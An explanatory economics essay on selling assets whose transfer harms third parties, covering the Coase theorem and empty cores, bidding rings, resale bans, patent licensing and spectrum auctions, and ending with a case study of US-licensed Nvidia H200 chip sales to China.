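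| C pays S 1 instead of paying B, and S sells to A for 3.9 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 0 | −1 |
| B offers S 5.5 and buys the asset | 5.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −3 |

Each change benefits everyone who has to agree to it. After the last change, C can again pay B not to buy, and the cycle continues.

The argument assumes that the seller can't force the asset on an unwilling buyer. Its other assumptions favor stability, because a group considering leaving expects everyone else to respond in the way that hurts it most. Even under these assumptions, some group gains by leaving.

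A stable agreement can exist if one buyer values the asset highly enough. Among other conditions, that value must be at least twice the total harm the losers would suffer from the sale. The losers can offer to pay the seller not to sell and the buyer not to buy. For both to refuse, each must gain at least as much from the sale as the losers lose.

Even the first patent example has no stable agreement, although A would win any ordinary auction. If A owns the patent, the four parties' payoffs total 219. The three firms can guarantee themselves a combined payoff of 0 by all refusing to buy, so the laboratory can get at most 219 in a stable agreement. The laboratory, B and C can agree to sell the patent to B and share 200, so A can get at most 19. Together, the laboratory and A would therefore get at most 238, but they could make a deal worth 441 by themselves.

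#### What this does to the Coase theorem

In 1981, Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen challenged the Coase theorem with an empty-core example involving two polluting factories and a laundry. Total profits would be highest if both factories closed, but they argued that if the factories weren't liable for the damage, the laundry couldn't get both to close by paying them. Vind (1992), in *The Empty Core or the Empty Theorem*, quotes their conclusion that the theorem "cannot be proved if the core of the game is empty". In *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, Ronald Coase declined to judge the value of core theory and explained why the example hadn't changed his views.

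Part of the trouble is that economists disagree about what the Coase theorem says. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020) explains this in a history of the controversy. Bargaining can still end efficiently when the core is empty. In the example with S, A, B and C, the parties may run out of time while A has the asset, which would be efficient, or while B has it. The empty core means only that freedom to bargain doesn't guarantee that A will end up with the asset.

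One reply is that people can't keep breaking agreements without eventually losing something. Guzzini and Palestrini, in *The empty core in the Coase theorem*, add a cost of switching arrangements, which they link to reputation. If S would lose 2 in future business by breaking its first deal with A, B's offer of 5 is no longer attractive. Even an offer of just under 6 would leave S with less than the 4 it gets from A.

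Gomes and Jehiel show that parties reach the efficient outcome at once, whether they are patient or impatient, if they can sign binding contracts about all their future actions. In the example, all four parties could sign a contract that gives A the asset, divides the 4 and forbids later deals. They would accept it if each expected to do better with it than without it. So the efficiency claim requires easy bargaining, and it also requires everyone affected to take part and be able to commit to a contract before a smaller group makes its own deal.

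### When bidders agree not to compete

Bidders can also make side deals against the seller. In a *bidding ring*, the members choose one member to buy, and the others hold back their bids in return for a share of the savings. The ring has to find out which member values the asset most, but each member's value is private. Without externalities, rings can still work very well, because side payments can give members a reason to report their values truthfully.

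Collusion is harder when losing bidders are harmed by a rival's win. *Collusion in Auctions with Externalities* (Caillaud and Jehiel, 1998) considers buyers who would each rather nobody won than a rival did. A ring of such buyers has to decide whether any member should buy the asset, as well as which one. Suppose the ring can get the asset for free and each of its two members would lose 50 if the other got it. The ring should buy only if one member values the asset at more than 50, but each member's value is known only to that member.

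Caillaud and Jehiel found that a ring of colluding bidders can make a decision that is inefficient for its own members, even with side payments. When the harms are of intermediate size, the seller may accept that a ring will form and deliberately design the auction to induce inefficient decisions it can profit from.

A ring's members may also disagree about whom to include. Biran's *Strategic Collusion in Auctions with Externalities* models talks before a first-price auction and finds that all the bidders join a single ring if losers don't care who wins. When losers do care, a bidder may demand compensation for the harm it will suffer when the ring's chosen buyer wins. If, for example, it wants 6 to join but its competition would raise the price by only 4, the other members do better to leave it out and pay the higher price. *Core stable bidding rings in independent private value auctions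 with externalities* likewise finds that some bidders may prefer a smaller ring to one that includes everybody.

So a seller of a feared asset may face less collusion than a seller of an ordinary one, but collusion does more harm to a seller that relies on threats. The threats described earlier work by singling out one party at a time. Gomes and Jehiel show that most of these threats stop working if the parties a seller approaches can coordinate their answers and pay each other. The parties can then organize a boycott like the one described earlier, and the seller can do no better than make a simple offer that lapses if anyone declines.

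That protection for the payers is useful when the threat is a kind of extortion. But the threats also made the seller choose the efficient owner, so without them the asset can again end up with the wrong one.

### What can hold a transfer in place, and at what cost

#### Resale bans

The simplest protection is to forbid resale, as some governments have done with mobile-phone licences. The European Commission's remedy in the Perrier case included a narrower ban on resale to Nestlé or BSN.

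A ban on resale makes the regulator's mistakes permanent, as well as its good decisions. In the four-firm example, free resale always produces a total of 6.1. A regulator that bans resale gets 6.5 if it gives the asset to firm 1, but only 6 if it wrongly chooses firm 3 or 4. If those are the only mistakes it might make, the ban is worthwhile when the regulator has more than a 20% chance of picking firm 1.

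The best owner may also change over time. Jehiel (2018), in *Resale Markets*, accepts that resale is necessary to correct misallocations, even though it can't be relied on to do so. A ban on sales to particular owners keeps more of this benefit than a ban on all resale. In the example with X, Y and Z, forbidding X to sell to Z is enough to let Y sell to X, and X could still sell back to Y if their needs changed.

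The authority also has to detect violations of the ban, which is difficult if the asset is small and portable, as the smuggling of AI chips shows. A company that can't sell an asset may be able to lease it or sell the subsidiary that owns it. A ban that doesn't cover these routes may do little except make the transfer harder to see.

#### Vetoes

A veto is more flexible than a ban because it allows any sale that the losers agree to. The regulator also does not need to know the harm table, provided that the parties know it and bargain sensibly.

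When every firm must agree to a transfer, one firm can block a worthwhile sale by understating its gain. In the four-firm example, when firm 2 has the asset, the other firms together gain 10.5 from moving it to firm 1, and firm 2 needs at least 10.1 to agree. If firm 4 claims to gain only 1.5 instead of 2, hoping to pay less, the offers add up to 10 and the sale fails. The more parties have a veto, the more of them can hold out for a better share. Gomes and Jehiel warn that unanimity can be very inefficient in practice, and they don't recommend it as a general rule.

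A veto also protects only the parties who hold it. Consumers and small firms may be too scattered to use one, so somebody would have to use it for them. Giving a veto to competitors but not to consumers could make matters worse, since competitors may block a sale to keep prices from falling.

#### Destruction

When the parties pay an owner not to sell, they get only a promise, and the owner can come back the following year and ask for more. Destroying the asset prevents this by ruling out every later sale.

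Destroying the asset gives up everything it could have been worth. This makes sense when every possible owner would do more harm than good, as in the earlier example with an entrant and two incumbents. In the four-firm example, it would give up at least 6. Destruction is also irreversible, so a party that may have overestimated the harm should be more reluctant to destroy an asset than to lock it away.

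The parties still have to decide who pays for the asset's destruction. Each incumbent would like the other to pay, just as each would like the other to buy. The incumbents also need proof that the owner has destroyed the asset and hasn't kept a second one.

#### Deposits

A buyer can make its promises more believable by putting down a deposit that it loses if it breaks them. The deposit must be larger than the profit from breaking the promise, but it can be much smaller than the value of the asset. Firm 1 would gain 2.6 by selling to firm 2 in the last round, so a deposit of 3 would stop the sale.

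It matters who receives the forfeited deposit. If firm 1 has to pay firm 3 its loss of 1 and firm 4 its loss of 2, the deposit works as if those two firms held vetoes at prices agreed in advance, and firm 1 won't make the harmful sale. But if firm 2's value rose from 10.1 to 11, the sale would become efficient, and firm 1 would gain 3.5 from it, enough to cover the 3 it would owe. An outright ban would prevent that sale, and so might a deposit of 10.

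Setting the right deposit requires estimating the harm before it happens. The deposit also ties up money, which can exclude a good owner that has little cash. An independent party has to hold it, and a court or other authority must be able to decide whether the owner has broken its promise. Ukraine's security assurances had no such deposit behind them. One would have required a holder both sides trusted and a sum large enough to outweigh the gains from an invasion, and there may be no such sum for harms of that size.

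## Assets that can be copied or sold in several units

The holder of a patent, a data set or a piece of software can sell it to one party, to several or to everyone, whereas a weapon goes to one owner. The seller therefore has to choose how many buyers to sell to, and which ones. Each extra sale brings in another payment but usually makes the asset worth less to the other buyers, who now face another well-equipped competitor.

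### Two firms and a cheaper process

Suppose two equal firms make the same product, and each chooses its output as in the earlier patent examples. The price would be 60 above the unit cost at zero output, and would fall by 1 with every unit sold. Each firm makes 20 units and earns 400. A laboratory outside the industry then develops a process that cuts the unit cost by 6. If only one firm has a licence, it makes 24 units and earns 576, while the other makes 18 and earns 324. If both have a licence, each makes 22 units and earns 484.

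| | Competitor has no licence | Competitor has a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Profit without a licence | 400 | 324 |
| Profit with a licence | 576 | 484 |
| Most the firm will pay | 176 | 160 |

At a price just under 160, buying is a dominant strategy, so both firms buy. Each ends up with about 324, 76 less than it earned before the process existed. The laboratory collects about 320, but the process raises the firms' joint profit by only 168, from 800 to 968. The other 152 comes out of what the firms were already earning. Both would be better off if neither bought, but then either could gain 16 by buying alone.

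The laboratory could not collect more in lump sums even with the threats described earlier. The worst harm to each firm is 76 and the best total is 168, so the formula for the seller's maximum revenue gives 76 + 76 + 168 = 320. With a single asset, collecting the maximum depended on threats the seller might not want to carry out, but here the laboratory only has to keep its price. If one firm refuses, the other still buys, because buying is profitable whatever its competitor does.

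### One licence or two

If the laboratory auctions a single licence instead, a firm earns 576 if it wins and 324 if it loses, so both bid 252. The winner pays 252 and is left with 324, the same as the loser. The firms keep 648 between them under either method, so the laboratory earns more by selling two licences, which raise joint profit from 900 to 968.

Giebe and Wolfstetter (2007), in *License Auctions with Royalty Contracts for (Winners and) Losers*, explain why a firm bids less when there are enough licences for every firm. If licences are scarce, a firm that drops out can't reduce the number of licensed competitors, because another bidder takes its place, but if there are enough for every firm, its licence goes unsold. Firms also don't have to compete when there are enough licences and could get them by bidding zero, so the laboratory selling them has to set a minimum price.

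The laboratory earns more from selling one licence than two when the cost cut is large. With a cut of 48, one licence sells for 2,688 at auction, while two bring in 2,560 together. The laboratory would gain 128 by selling only one, but consumers would be 1,024 worse off than with two. This is an example of Katz and Shapiro's finding that a seller's incentives to spread an innovation are typically too low.

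A firm will pay for an exclusive licence only if it trusts the laboratory not to sell another. In the original example, once one firm has paid 252, the laboratory could sell a second licence to its competitor for 160. The first firm's profit would fall from 576 to 484, leaving it with 232 after the fee. A firm that expects this will pay no more than 160 for a licence described as exclusive. A contract can solve the problem if a court will enforce it. If the asset is easy to copy, the seller also has to stop the buyer from selling copies, since the buyer can sell them and still keep the asset.

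### Fees, royalties and the number of licences

According to Rtischev's *Licensing of a lower-cost production process to an asymmetric Cournot duopoly* (2009), Katz and Shapiro's results hold under any kind of competition in which buyers are identical, a licence raises its holder's profit, and unlicensed firms lose whenever another competitor gets a licence. Under these conditions, the most profitable way of selling licences leaves both licensed and unlicensed firms worse off than before the invention.

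Morton Kamien and Yair Tauman's *Fees versus royalties and the private value of a patent* (1986) found that a fixed fee is better for both the inventor and consumers than a royalty on each unit sold. It also found that the inventor sells to a single producer only if the innovation is "drastic", meaning that one licensed firm would take the whole market. In the two-firm example, the laboratory can charge at most 176 if it sells just one licence at a posted price, much less than the 320 it earns by selling to both firms. Selling to one firm earns more only if the cost cut exceeds 60, and a cut of 60 already drives the other firm out. In an auction the threshold is only 40, because firms bid more when they know that a competitor will get the licence if they don't.

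*Optimal licensing of cost-reducing innovation* (1992), co-written with Shmuel Oren, extended the analysis to more kinds of demand. Auctioning licences was the inventor's best strategy unless the innovation was small, and firms' profits fell under both auctions and fixed fees. Sen and Tauman (2018), in *Patent licensing in a Cournot oligopoly*, restate the earlier result on how many licences to sell. If m licensed firms are enough to drive out all the others, an inventor charging fixed fees should never sell more than m licences. Larger innovations therefore tend to go to fewer firms.

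The methods compare as follows in the two-firm example:

| How the laboratory sells | Its revenue | Each firm's final profit | Consumers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee of 160, open to both firms | 320 | 324 | 168 |
| Auction of one licence | 252 | 324 | 82 |
| Royalty of 6 a unit, open to both firms | 240 | 400 | 0 |
| Auction of one licence, with a royalty of 6 a unit for the loser | 360 | 324 | 82 |

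A royalty of 6 per unit cancels the saving, so the firms produce as much as before and consumers gain nothing. Giebe and Wolfstetter propose the last method, in which the loser gets a royalty contract. The loser makes its 18 units with the cheaper process and pays the laboratory the saving of 108. This leaves it no better off than without the contract, so the firms still bid 252 for the licence.

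This method earns the laboratory 360, although the total gain to the laboratory, the firms and consumers is only 290. If the laboratory spent 340 developing the process, it would profit from a project that cost more than it was worth. Katz and Shapiro also found that incentives to develop an innovation may be excessive.

Real contracts use royalties much more than early theorists recommended. Sen and Tauman cite a 1984 study of corporate licensing in which 39% of deals used royalties alone, 46% combined them with a fee and only 13% used a fee alone. Later theory partly explains this. Sen and Tauman find that royalties usually earn an outside inventor more than fees when the industry has many firms, though consumers still pay higher prices. Other economists have attributed the use of royalties to private information and to differences between firms' products.

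#### When the firms differ

Rtischev shows that some of these results fail if one firm starts with lower costs. Suppose a new process is better than the high-cost firm's but no better than the low-cost firm's. The low-cost firm may buy the exclusive licence just to shelve the process, as with the sleeping patents described earlier. If a series of inventors auction off such processes, the low-cost firm could keep buying licences until the fees had used up all its profit. Rtischev cautions that a firm that foresaw the later inventions might not behave this way. The high-cost firm is never worse off after such an auction and may be better off, so not every firm loses.

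A seller can also issue too many licences. Creane's *Socially excessive dissemination of patent licenses* finds that selling several can be the most profitable choice even when selling none would be best for society. A licence does the most damage when it helps an inefficient firm take sales from an efficient one, as in the earlier example of the high-cost firm C, so a regulator can't assume that wider licensing is always better.

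### Why more licences can mean fewer newcomers

*License Auctions and Market Structure* (Hoppe, Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2004) shows that a government's attempt to increase competition in mobile telephony by selling more licences can backfire when existing operators bid to keep newcomers out.

Suppose two incumbents earn 100 each. They would earn 60 each if one newcomer entered and 35 each if two did. A newcomer would earn the same as an incumbent but would have to spend 30 on a network, so it gains 30 as the third firm or 5 as the fourth. There are several potential newcomers, and the new licences are useful to the incumbents only for blocking entry.

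If the government auctions one licence, newcomers bid 30. Each incumbent would pay up to 40 to keep them out, but would rather the other incumbent paid. This is the war of attrition described earlier. If the incumbents follow the same strategy, each bids with 40% probability, so there is a 36% chance that neither bids and a newcomer wins the licence.

If the government auctions two licences, with a limit of one per firm, each incumbent buys one for 30. Neither can rely on the other to pay to keep newcomers out, because if it doesn't buy a licence, a newcomer will, and it will lose 40. No newcomer gets in, and the government earns 60 instead of 30. A third licence would have to go to a newcomer.

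The incumbents do need to trust each other. If they would still earn 50 each in a market of four, there is a second equilibrium in which both give up and two newcomers enter. An incumbent that expects one newcomer anyway would lose only 10 more if a second entered, so it won't pay 20 to keep the second out. In the Amsterdam experiment described earlier, students often failed to coordinate, though each incumbent there had to win three licences rather than one.

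European governments tried different numbers when they sold third-generation mobile licences in 2000:

| Country | Incumbents | Licences | New operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 5, with the largest reserved for a newcomer | 1 |
| Germany | 4 | 4 to 6, depending on the bids | 2 |

The Dutch result is what the theory predicts when there are as many licences as incumbents. But it doesn't prove that the incumbents were bidding to keep others out. They already had masts and customers, so they may have valued the licences more than new entrants did.

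#### Reserving licences for newcomers

Reserving a licence for a newcomer guarantees that one enters, and it can also leave the incumbents with too few licences to share the cost of blocking others. With two incumbents and two licences, reserving one brings in one newcomer and perhaps a second, because the incumbents again have to decide which of them will pay for the remaining licence.

The drawback of reserving a licence for a newcomer is that it may go to a firm that makes poor use of it. In a rescaled example from Hoppe and colleagues, the price is 100 minus total output, and three incumbents each have a unit cost of 80. Each of two new licences would cut an incumbent's unit cost to 76, but a newcomer with a licence would produce at 80. If two incumbents get the licences, the price is 83. If the government reserves one for a newcomer, the price is 83.2, even though four firms compete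 instead of three. The incumbents' combined profit also falls by more than the newcomer earns. If a licence cuts an incumbent's cost by only 2, reserving one lowers the price from 84 to 83.6, but the firms' combined profit falls by 17.8 while consumers gain only 6.5.

### Letting bidders decide how many firms there will be

A government rarely knows how much spectrum each operator needs. One solution is to sell small blocks and let bidders combine them, but bidders can then buy extra blocks to reduce the number of competitors.

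Jehiel and Moldovanu give an example with four identical blocks and five bidders. Each bidder needs one block to operate and may buy two. Suppose a firm with one block in a market of three firms earns 20, and a firm with two blocks in a market of two earns 50. A third firm will pay at most 20 for a block. A firm that already has one block would gain 30 from buying a second and keeping the third firm out, so it outbids the third firm. Two firms end up with two blocks each, at a price of 20 per block. The government could prevent this by selling one large licence and two small ones.

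The answer depends on why the extra block is valuable. If most of the 30 comes from better service, consumers may prefer two well-equipped firms. If most of it comes from having one fewer competitor, the firms are bidding for the right to charge more. The bids don't distinguish between these two sources of value, so the government has to estimate the effect on consumers another way. A monopoly licence would probably sell for the most, so high revenue isn't in itself a good sign.

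The German auction inspired the example. The government offered 12 blocks, and each winner had to take two or three, so the four incumbents could have bought them all. The last six bidders could have stopped at two blocks each for a total of DM 63 billion. Instead, the incumbents kept bidding for third blocks. They gave up after total bids had risen by another DM 35 billion, and the six firms still got two blocks each.

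Hoppe and colleagues quote a major investment bank's estimate that a German licence was worth €14.75 billion with six operators and €17.6 billion with four. By that estimate, pushing out both newcomers would have been worth about €2.9 billion to each incumbent. The extra bidding cost each firm about €3 billion and pushed out neither newcomer. By 2004, Hoppe and colleagues thought it almost certain that the two newcomers couldn't afford to build networks, so consumers may have got less competition than the number of licences sold suggests.

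### Selling information to competitors

Information is especially easy to sell in several copies, and the seller can choose how accurate to make each one. In *Information Sale and Competition*, Bimpikis, Crapis and Tahbaz-Salehi (2019) study a company that sells demand forecasts to competing firms, each of which already has a rough forecast.

If the firms compete on price, the company should sell its best forecast to all of them. A firm that learns demand is strong wants to raise its price, and it can charge even more if its competitors also know and raise theirs. Each buyer therefore makes the forecast more valuable to the others. In contrast, a licence to use a patented cheaper process can become less valuable to a firm when its competitor has one too. As in the earlier case of price competition, two equal firms that both had a licence would earn nothing from it.

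If the firms compete on quantity, they all produce more when they learn that demand is strong, and the extra output pushes the price back down. The company should still sell its best forecast to everyone if this effect is weak, but if the effect is strong enough, it earns more by leaving some firms out, selling a less accurate forecast, or both.

In one of the paper's numerical cases, the company's forecast is twice as precise as a firm's own, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. The company should hold something back if a firm would cut its output by more than 3 units when average output in the market rises by 1. If a firm would cut it by 5, the paper's formula gives two equally profitable options:

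- sell the best forecast to 60% of the firms
- sell everyone a forecast that is a third as precise

Either way of holding back earns the company about 7% more than selling its best forecast to everyone. If a firm would cut its output by 20, holding back raises the company's revenue by 120%. When the company degrades the forecast, it should also add a different random error to each copy so that buyers don't all make the same mistake.

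The company has more reason to hold back if firms can infer a forecast from their competitors' behaviour. If firms differ in their costs, the company should sell better forecasts, at higher prices, to the more efficient ones. *Selling information to competitive firms* (2018) finds that a monopoly seller may supply imprecise information even when the firms are perfectly competitive and precision costs nothing. Better information leads these firms to produce more, which lowers the price of their product and the amount they will pay for the information.

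Data companies do sell products of different quality, and Bimpikis and colleagues give Nielsen and Bloomberg as examples. This is weak evidence for the theory, because a company might also offer a cheaper version to reach customers with smaller budgets.

#### Buyers who can ignore what they bought

*Selling Information in Competitive Environments* (Bonatti, Dahleh and colleagues, 2022) considers a platform such as Amazon that knows which of two products a shopper wants. Each merchant gains 1 by offering the right product and loses up to α, depending on how many competitors do the same. Both amounts are multiplied by the merchant's profit margin, which the platform doesn't know.

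When α exceeds 1, the information makes the merchants worse off as a group. Suppose there are two merchants with a margin of 1, α is 1.5, and each guesses right half the time without help. Their payoffs are:

| | Competitor guesses | Competitor is informed |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant guesses | −0.25 | −1 |
| Merchant is informed | 0.25 | −0.5 |

Being informed is worth 0.5 to each merchant whatever the competitor does, so both will buy at any price below 0.5. They end up at −0.5 instead of −0.25, even before subtracting the price. In the patent example, the firms were worse off only after paying the laboratory, because the process itself raised their joint profit.

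The platform would like to sell exclusivity by telling one merchant the right product and the other the wrong one. But a merchant that received wrong advice too often would ignore it or do the opposite, so the platform can at most make the advice useless on average. It can give both merchants the right answer when neither would pay much, and use the trust this earns to mislead one of them when the other would pay a lot more. Bonatti and colleagues find that fiercer competition tightens this limit, although it makes exclusivity more valuable.

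Some merchants get worthless advice but pay anyway, to keep their competitors from always getting the right answer, much as BSN paid in the earlier example of a seller using threats. The threat is weaker here because the platform can decide what the others learn if a merchant refuses, but it can't stop that merchant from acting on what it already knows.

A platform can sell its information directly, by handing over the data, or indirectly, by showing a merchant's advertisement to the right shoppers. The two kinds of sale are equivalent in the theoretical model. In practice, an indirect sale has the advantage of giving the merchant nothing it can copy and resell. Similarly, a customer who uses an AI model on its developer's servers can't copy and resell the model.

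### When buyers want each other's company

A popular store in a shopping centre brings in customers for its neighbours, so how much each shop will pay depends on which others will be there. Chade and Aseff's *An Optimal Auction with Identity-Dependent Externalities* derives the most profitable way to sell several units to such buyers when each has private information. In their model, if these effects are large enough, no method earns a developer more than selling the units in sequence, using a procedure already common in practice.

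An invented example shows how a developer can lose money by selling each unit to the highest bidder. A department store would pay 20 for the large unit in a new centre, and a furniture warehouse would pay 30. Two small shops would pay 25 each to be near the department store but only 5 each to be near the warehouse. If the developer auctions the large unit first, the warehouse wins by matching the department store's limit of 20, and the shops then pay 5 each, for a total of 30. If the developer instead sells the large unit to the department store for 20, the shops pay 25 each, for a total of 70. Giving the department store the unit for free would still earn the developer 50.

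The small shops will pay 25 only once they are sure the department store is coming, so the developer has a reason to sign the department store first. The department store may have a similar worry if it needs the small shops to attract customers. The developer then has to promise to fill the other units, whereas the laboratory selling an exclusive licence had to promise to stop selling.

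## Selling AI chips to companies in a rival country

In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell its H200 to approved customers in China if the United States received a 25% cut of the sales. The H200 is a processor for training and running AI models. The Biden administration began restricting China's access to such chips in 2022 because it feared they would strengthen the Chinese military and erode America's lead in AI. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) recounts this history and reports that Nvidia still can't sell China its newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips.

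The sellers are Nvidia and a smaller American competitor, AMD, whose MI325X chip is roughly equivalent to Nvidia's H200. The buyers are Chinese companies such as Tencent and Alibaba. The sales need a licence from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In most of the models described earlier, one seller decides who gets the asset and on what terms. Here, Nvidia chooses its customers and prices, but BIS can approve a sale, refuse it or attach conditions. China's government can also block a purchase. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, told CNBC that sales were limited because Beijing had not authorised imports.

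The seller in the 1996 model would charge the United States for not selling chips to China, but Nvidia can't, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can refuse it an export licence.

American AI companies say the sales harm them because they may have to wait longer for chips and then compete with better-equipped Chinese companies. Members of Congress from both parties say the sales endanger national security. Chinese chipmakers lose customers too, but many people in Washington would count that as a benefit.

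### What BIS approved and what Nvidia shipped

On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records that the government normally keeps confidential, and announced the release in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License Information for China* (2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved 879,868 of the 3,444,160 AI chips that companies asked to sell to China, or 26%, according to a BIS summary reported in J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026).

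The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some approved buyers joined the list only after BIS had cleared their licences. In AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), the former US official Chris McGuire calls it "astonishing" that over 30% of the chips sent to China went to such companies. The four companies accounted for 31% of the chips approved, but the records don't show how many were shipped.

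As of 11 May, the records listed the licences as "approved, not shipped". In July, a Commerce Department official told the committee that shipments had begun but that there had been "very few". Reuters later reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Assuming a price of $30,000 per chip, that would be about 80,000 chips, or 9% of the number approved.

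By mid-November Nvidia had stopped these shipments, though it had licences for them. Its forecast for the next quarter includes no revenue from selling data-centre processors to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The $2.4 billion was about 2% of Nvidia's reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, so the company could afford to stop.

### Filling in the signs

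Nobody has published credible numbers for a full harm table, but we can infer the sign (positive or negative) of most entries from the public arguments. The table below compares a licensed sale with a refusal.

| Party | As supporters of sales see it | As opponents see it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD | Gain | Gain |
| Chinese buyer | Gain | Gain |
| US Treasury | Gain | Small gain |
| American AI companies | Little or no loss | Loss |
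| American and allied security | Gain in the long run | Loss |
| Chinese chipmakers | Large loss | Little or no loss |

The two sides agree about the companies that trade and disagree about nearly everyone else. Their disagreement about security depends heavily on whether American chips take business from Chinese chipmakers (the last row). If they do, a sale now could leave China with fewer chips later. But if Chinese chipmakers can sell everything they make anyway, a sale gives China more chips.

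An economist adding up everyone's payoffs would include Tencent's gain from better chips. An American official may give that gain no weight, or may see it as the source of the harm.

### The case for selling

A company that buys Nvidia's chips trains its engineers to use Nvidia's software and writes its own programs to run on it. Switching to a Chinese supplier later means redoing much of that work. The sale also pays for research at Nvidia instead of at a Chinese competitor. The Trump administration wanted to flood global markets with American chips, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), and these two effects are the best reason for including China.

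Refusing to sell may end up helping China's chip industry. Tencent will still want chips, and a Chinese chipmaker that gets its orders will have more money and more practice. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports the argument that American controls could encourage China to develop its own technology.

The administration also argues that the chips it is selling are generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). If so, the United States can take the money and the customers while keeping its lead.

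### The case for refusing

Imported chips give a company computing power as soon as it installs them, while any harm to Chinese chipmakers is only predicted. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, argues in *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances Chip Security Act* that AI chips already shape fighting in Ukraine and Iran and influence decisions about nuclear weapons. On this view, even an older chip is dangerous if the buyer would otherwise have none.

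Opponents can also point to the results of earlier controls. In April 2026, after a classified briefing, Mast and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee said controls on chips and chipmaking equipment had strengthened America's advantage. Their statement, *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026), is hard to weigh because the evidence is secret and both men favour tighter controls.

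Opponents' best reply to the argument that sales would keep China dependent on American chips is that China's government is already trying to prevent that dependence. The Congressional Research Service notes that China seeks self-reliance and restricts foreign companies' access to its market as its own companies catch up. In that case, American chips would fill the gaps until Chinese chips were ready.

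Customers who expect to lose their supply are also hard to make dependent. The United States restricted these chips in 2022 and allowed the H200 in late 2025, but Nvidia stopped shipping it within a year. This history gives Chinese companies good reason to keep a domestic supplier, even if the American chip is better. The United States would need to commit to steady sales to make them dependent, but it wants their dependence partly so that it can threaten to cut them off.

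### How many Chinese chips does each sale replace?

A simple calculation shows what the two sides would have to find out. Suppose American companies sell China 100 units of computing power, some of which replaces Chinese chips the buyers would otherwise have bought. Suppose also that for each unit of orders they lose, Chinese chipmakers have less money to expand and so make one unit less later.

| Share of the sale that replaces Chinese chips | Computing power China gains now | Computing power it loses later | Overall change |
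|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | +100 |
| 20% | 80 | 20 | +60 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 70% | 30 | 70 | −40 |

If each unit of orders that Chinese chipmakers lose reduces their later output by k units, a sale reduces China's total computing power when it replaces Chinese chips at a rate above 1/(1 + k). With k = 3, the threshold is 25%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that a unit of computing power is equally useful whenever it arrives. An official who thinks the next two years will decide the contest should care much more about the second column than the third.

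The share of American chip sales that replace Chinese chips depends mainly on what limits Chinese chipmakers' output. American sales can hurt these companies if they lack customers. But if they are short of factories and equipment, they will sell every chip they can make, and American sales will replace almost none of them.

The licensing records are weak evidence that Chinese companies would keep buying domestic chips. If these companies really wanted 3.4 million American chips and could get only a quarter of them, they would still be short and would buy whatever they could at home. But a seller that expects BIS to cut its request has a reason to request more chips than its customers want. Nvidia applied to send Tencent 445,000 H200s, about three times as many as BIS approved for Tencent in total.

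BIS can choose how many chips to license. A small quota limits the harm to American security but leaves Chinese chipmakers with plenty of customers. A quota large enough to take those customers away would first give China a great deal of computing power. Supporters of sales therefore can't defend the licences as both a small concession and a serious blow to Chinese chipmakers.

Beijing's reluctance to authorise imports is better evidence for the supporters. If it expected American chips to do China more good than harm, it would have little reason to keep them out. Chinese companies want the chips because each gets the full benefit of its own purchase and bears little of the loss to Chinese chipmakers, so Beijing faces an externality of its own. But Beijing could also be holding out for better terms, or worrying that the chips contain hidden weaknesses. If it admits only the chips that Chinese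 companies can't yet replace, those imports will displace very few Chinese chips.

Nvidia's halt helps test whether Chinese chipmakers had spare capacity. If they did, their output should rise as they take over Nvidia's orders. If they were already making all they could, output should stay on its earlier path while prices and waiting times increase. The test is rough because Nvidia had shipped few chips before the halt and the United States tightened other rules in the same month.

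#### What the buyers will do with the chips

The parties also disagree about how dangerous each buyer is. The Pentagon's list is relevant, but a company can be on it and still use its chips for games, shopping and chatbots. Tencent knows much better than BIS what it would do with 150,000 chips.

Asking is not enough to identify dangerous chip buyers, as with any buyers that privately know the harm they would cause. The House committee said that every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion to an unauthorised user as "low". BIS can't use a rating that is the same on every application to tell safe buyers from dangerous ones. Nvidia and AMD also had no reason to give a higher rating, since it could have lost them the sale.

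A BIS rule of January 2026 requires more. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China* (2026), the Chinese buyer must have export compliance procedures, including ways of screening its own customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. The test can confirm a chip's performance and security but provides no information about the buyer. For that, BIS would need records of what ran on the chips and inspectors who could check them. Such records would also help more than further argument to settle whether sales strengthen China's military.

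### What the 25% share does

If the government's share applied to all $2.4 billion in sales, the government was owed $600 million. The United States collects this money for allowing a transfer, unlike Ukraine, which received money partly for not transferring a feared asset.

A fee can lead to good decisions if it equals the harm the sale causes, which a flat 25% fee does not. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so a chip that sells for 100 costs about 25 to make. After paying the government 25, Nvidia still earns about 50.

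| Harm to other Americans | Nvidia's profit | Government's share | Total for Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 25 | 15 |
| 90 | 50 | 25 | −15 |

Nvidia wants to sell in both cases. With a fee equal to the harm, it would still make the first sale and earn 15, but it would give up the second because the fee of 90 would exceed its margin of 75. The fee would also vary with the buyer, so a company with close military ties would pay more than a carmaker.

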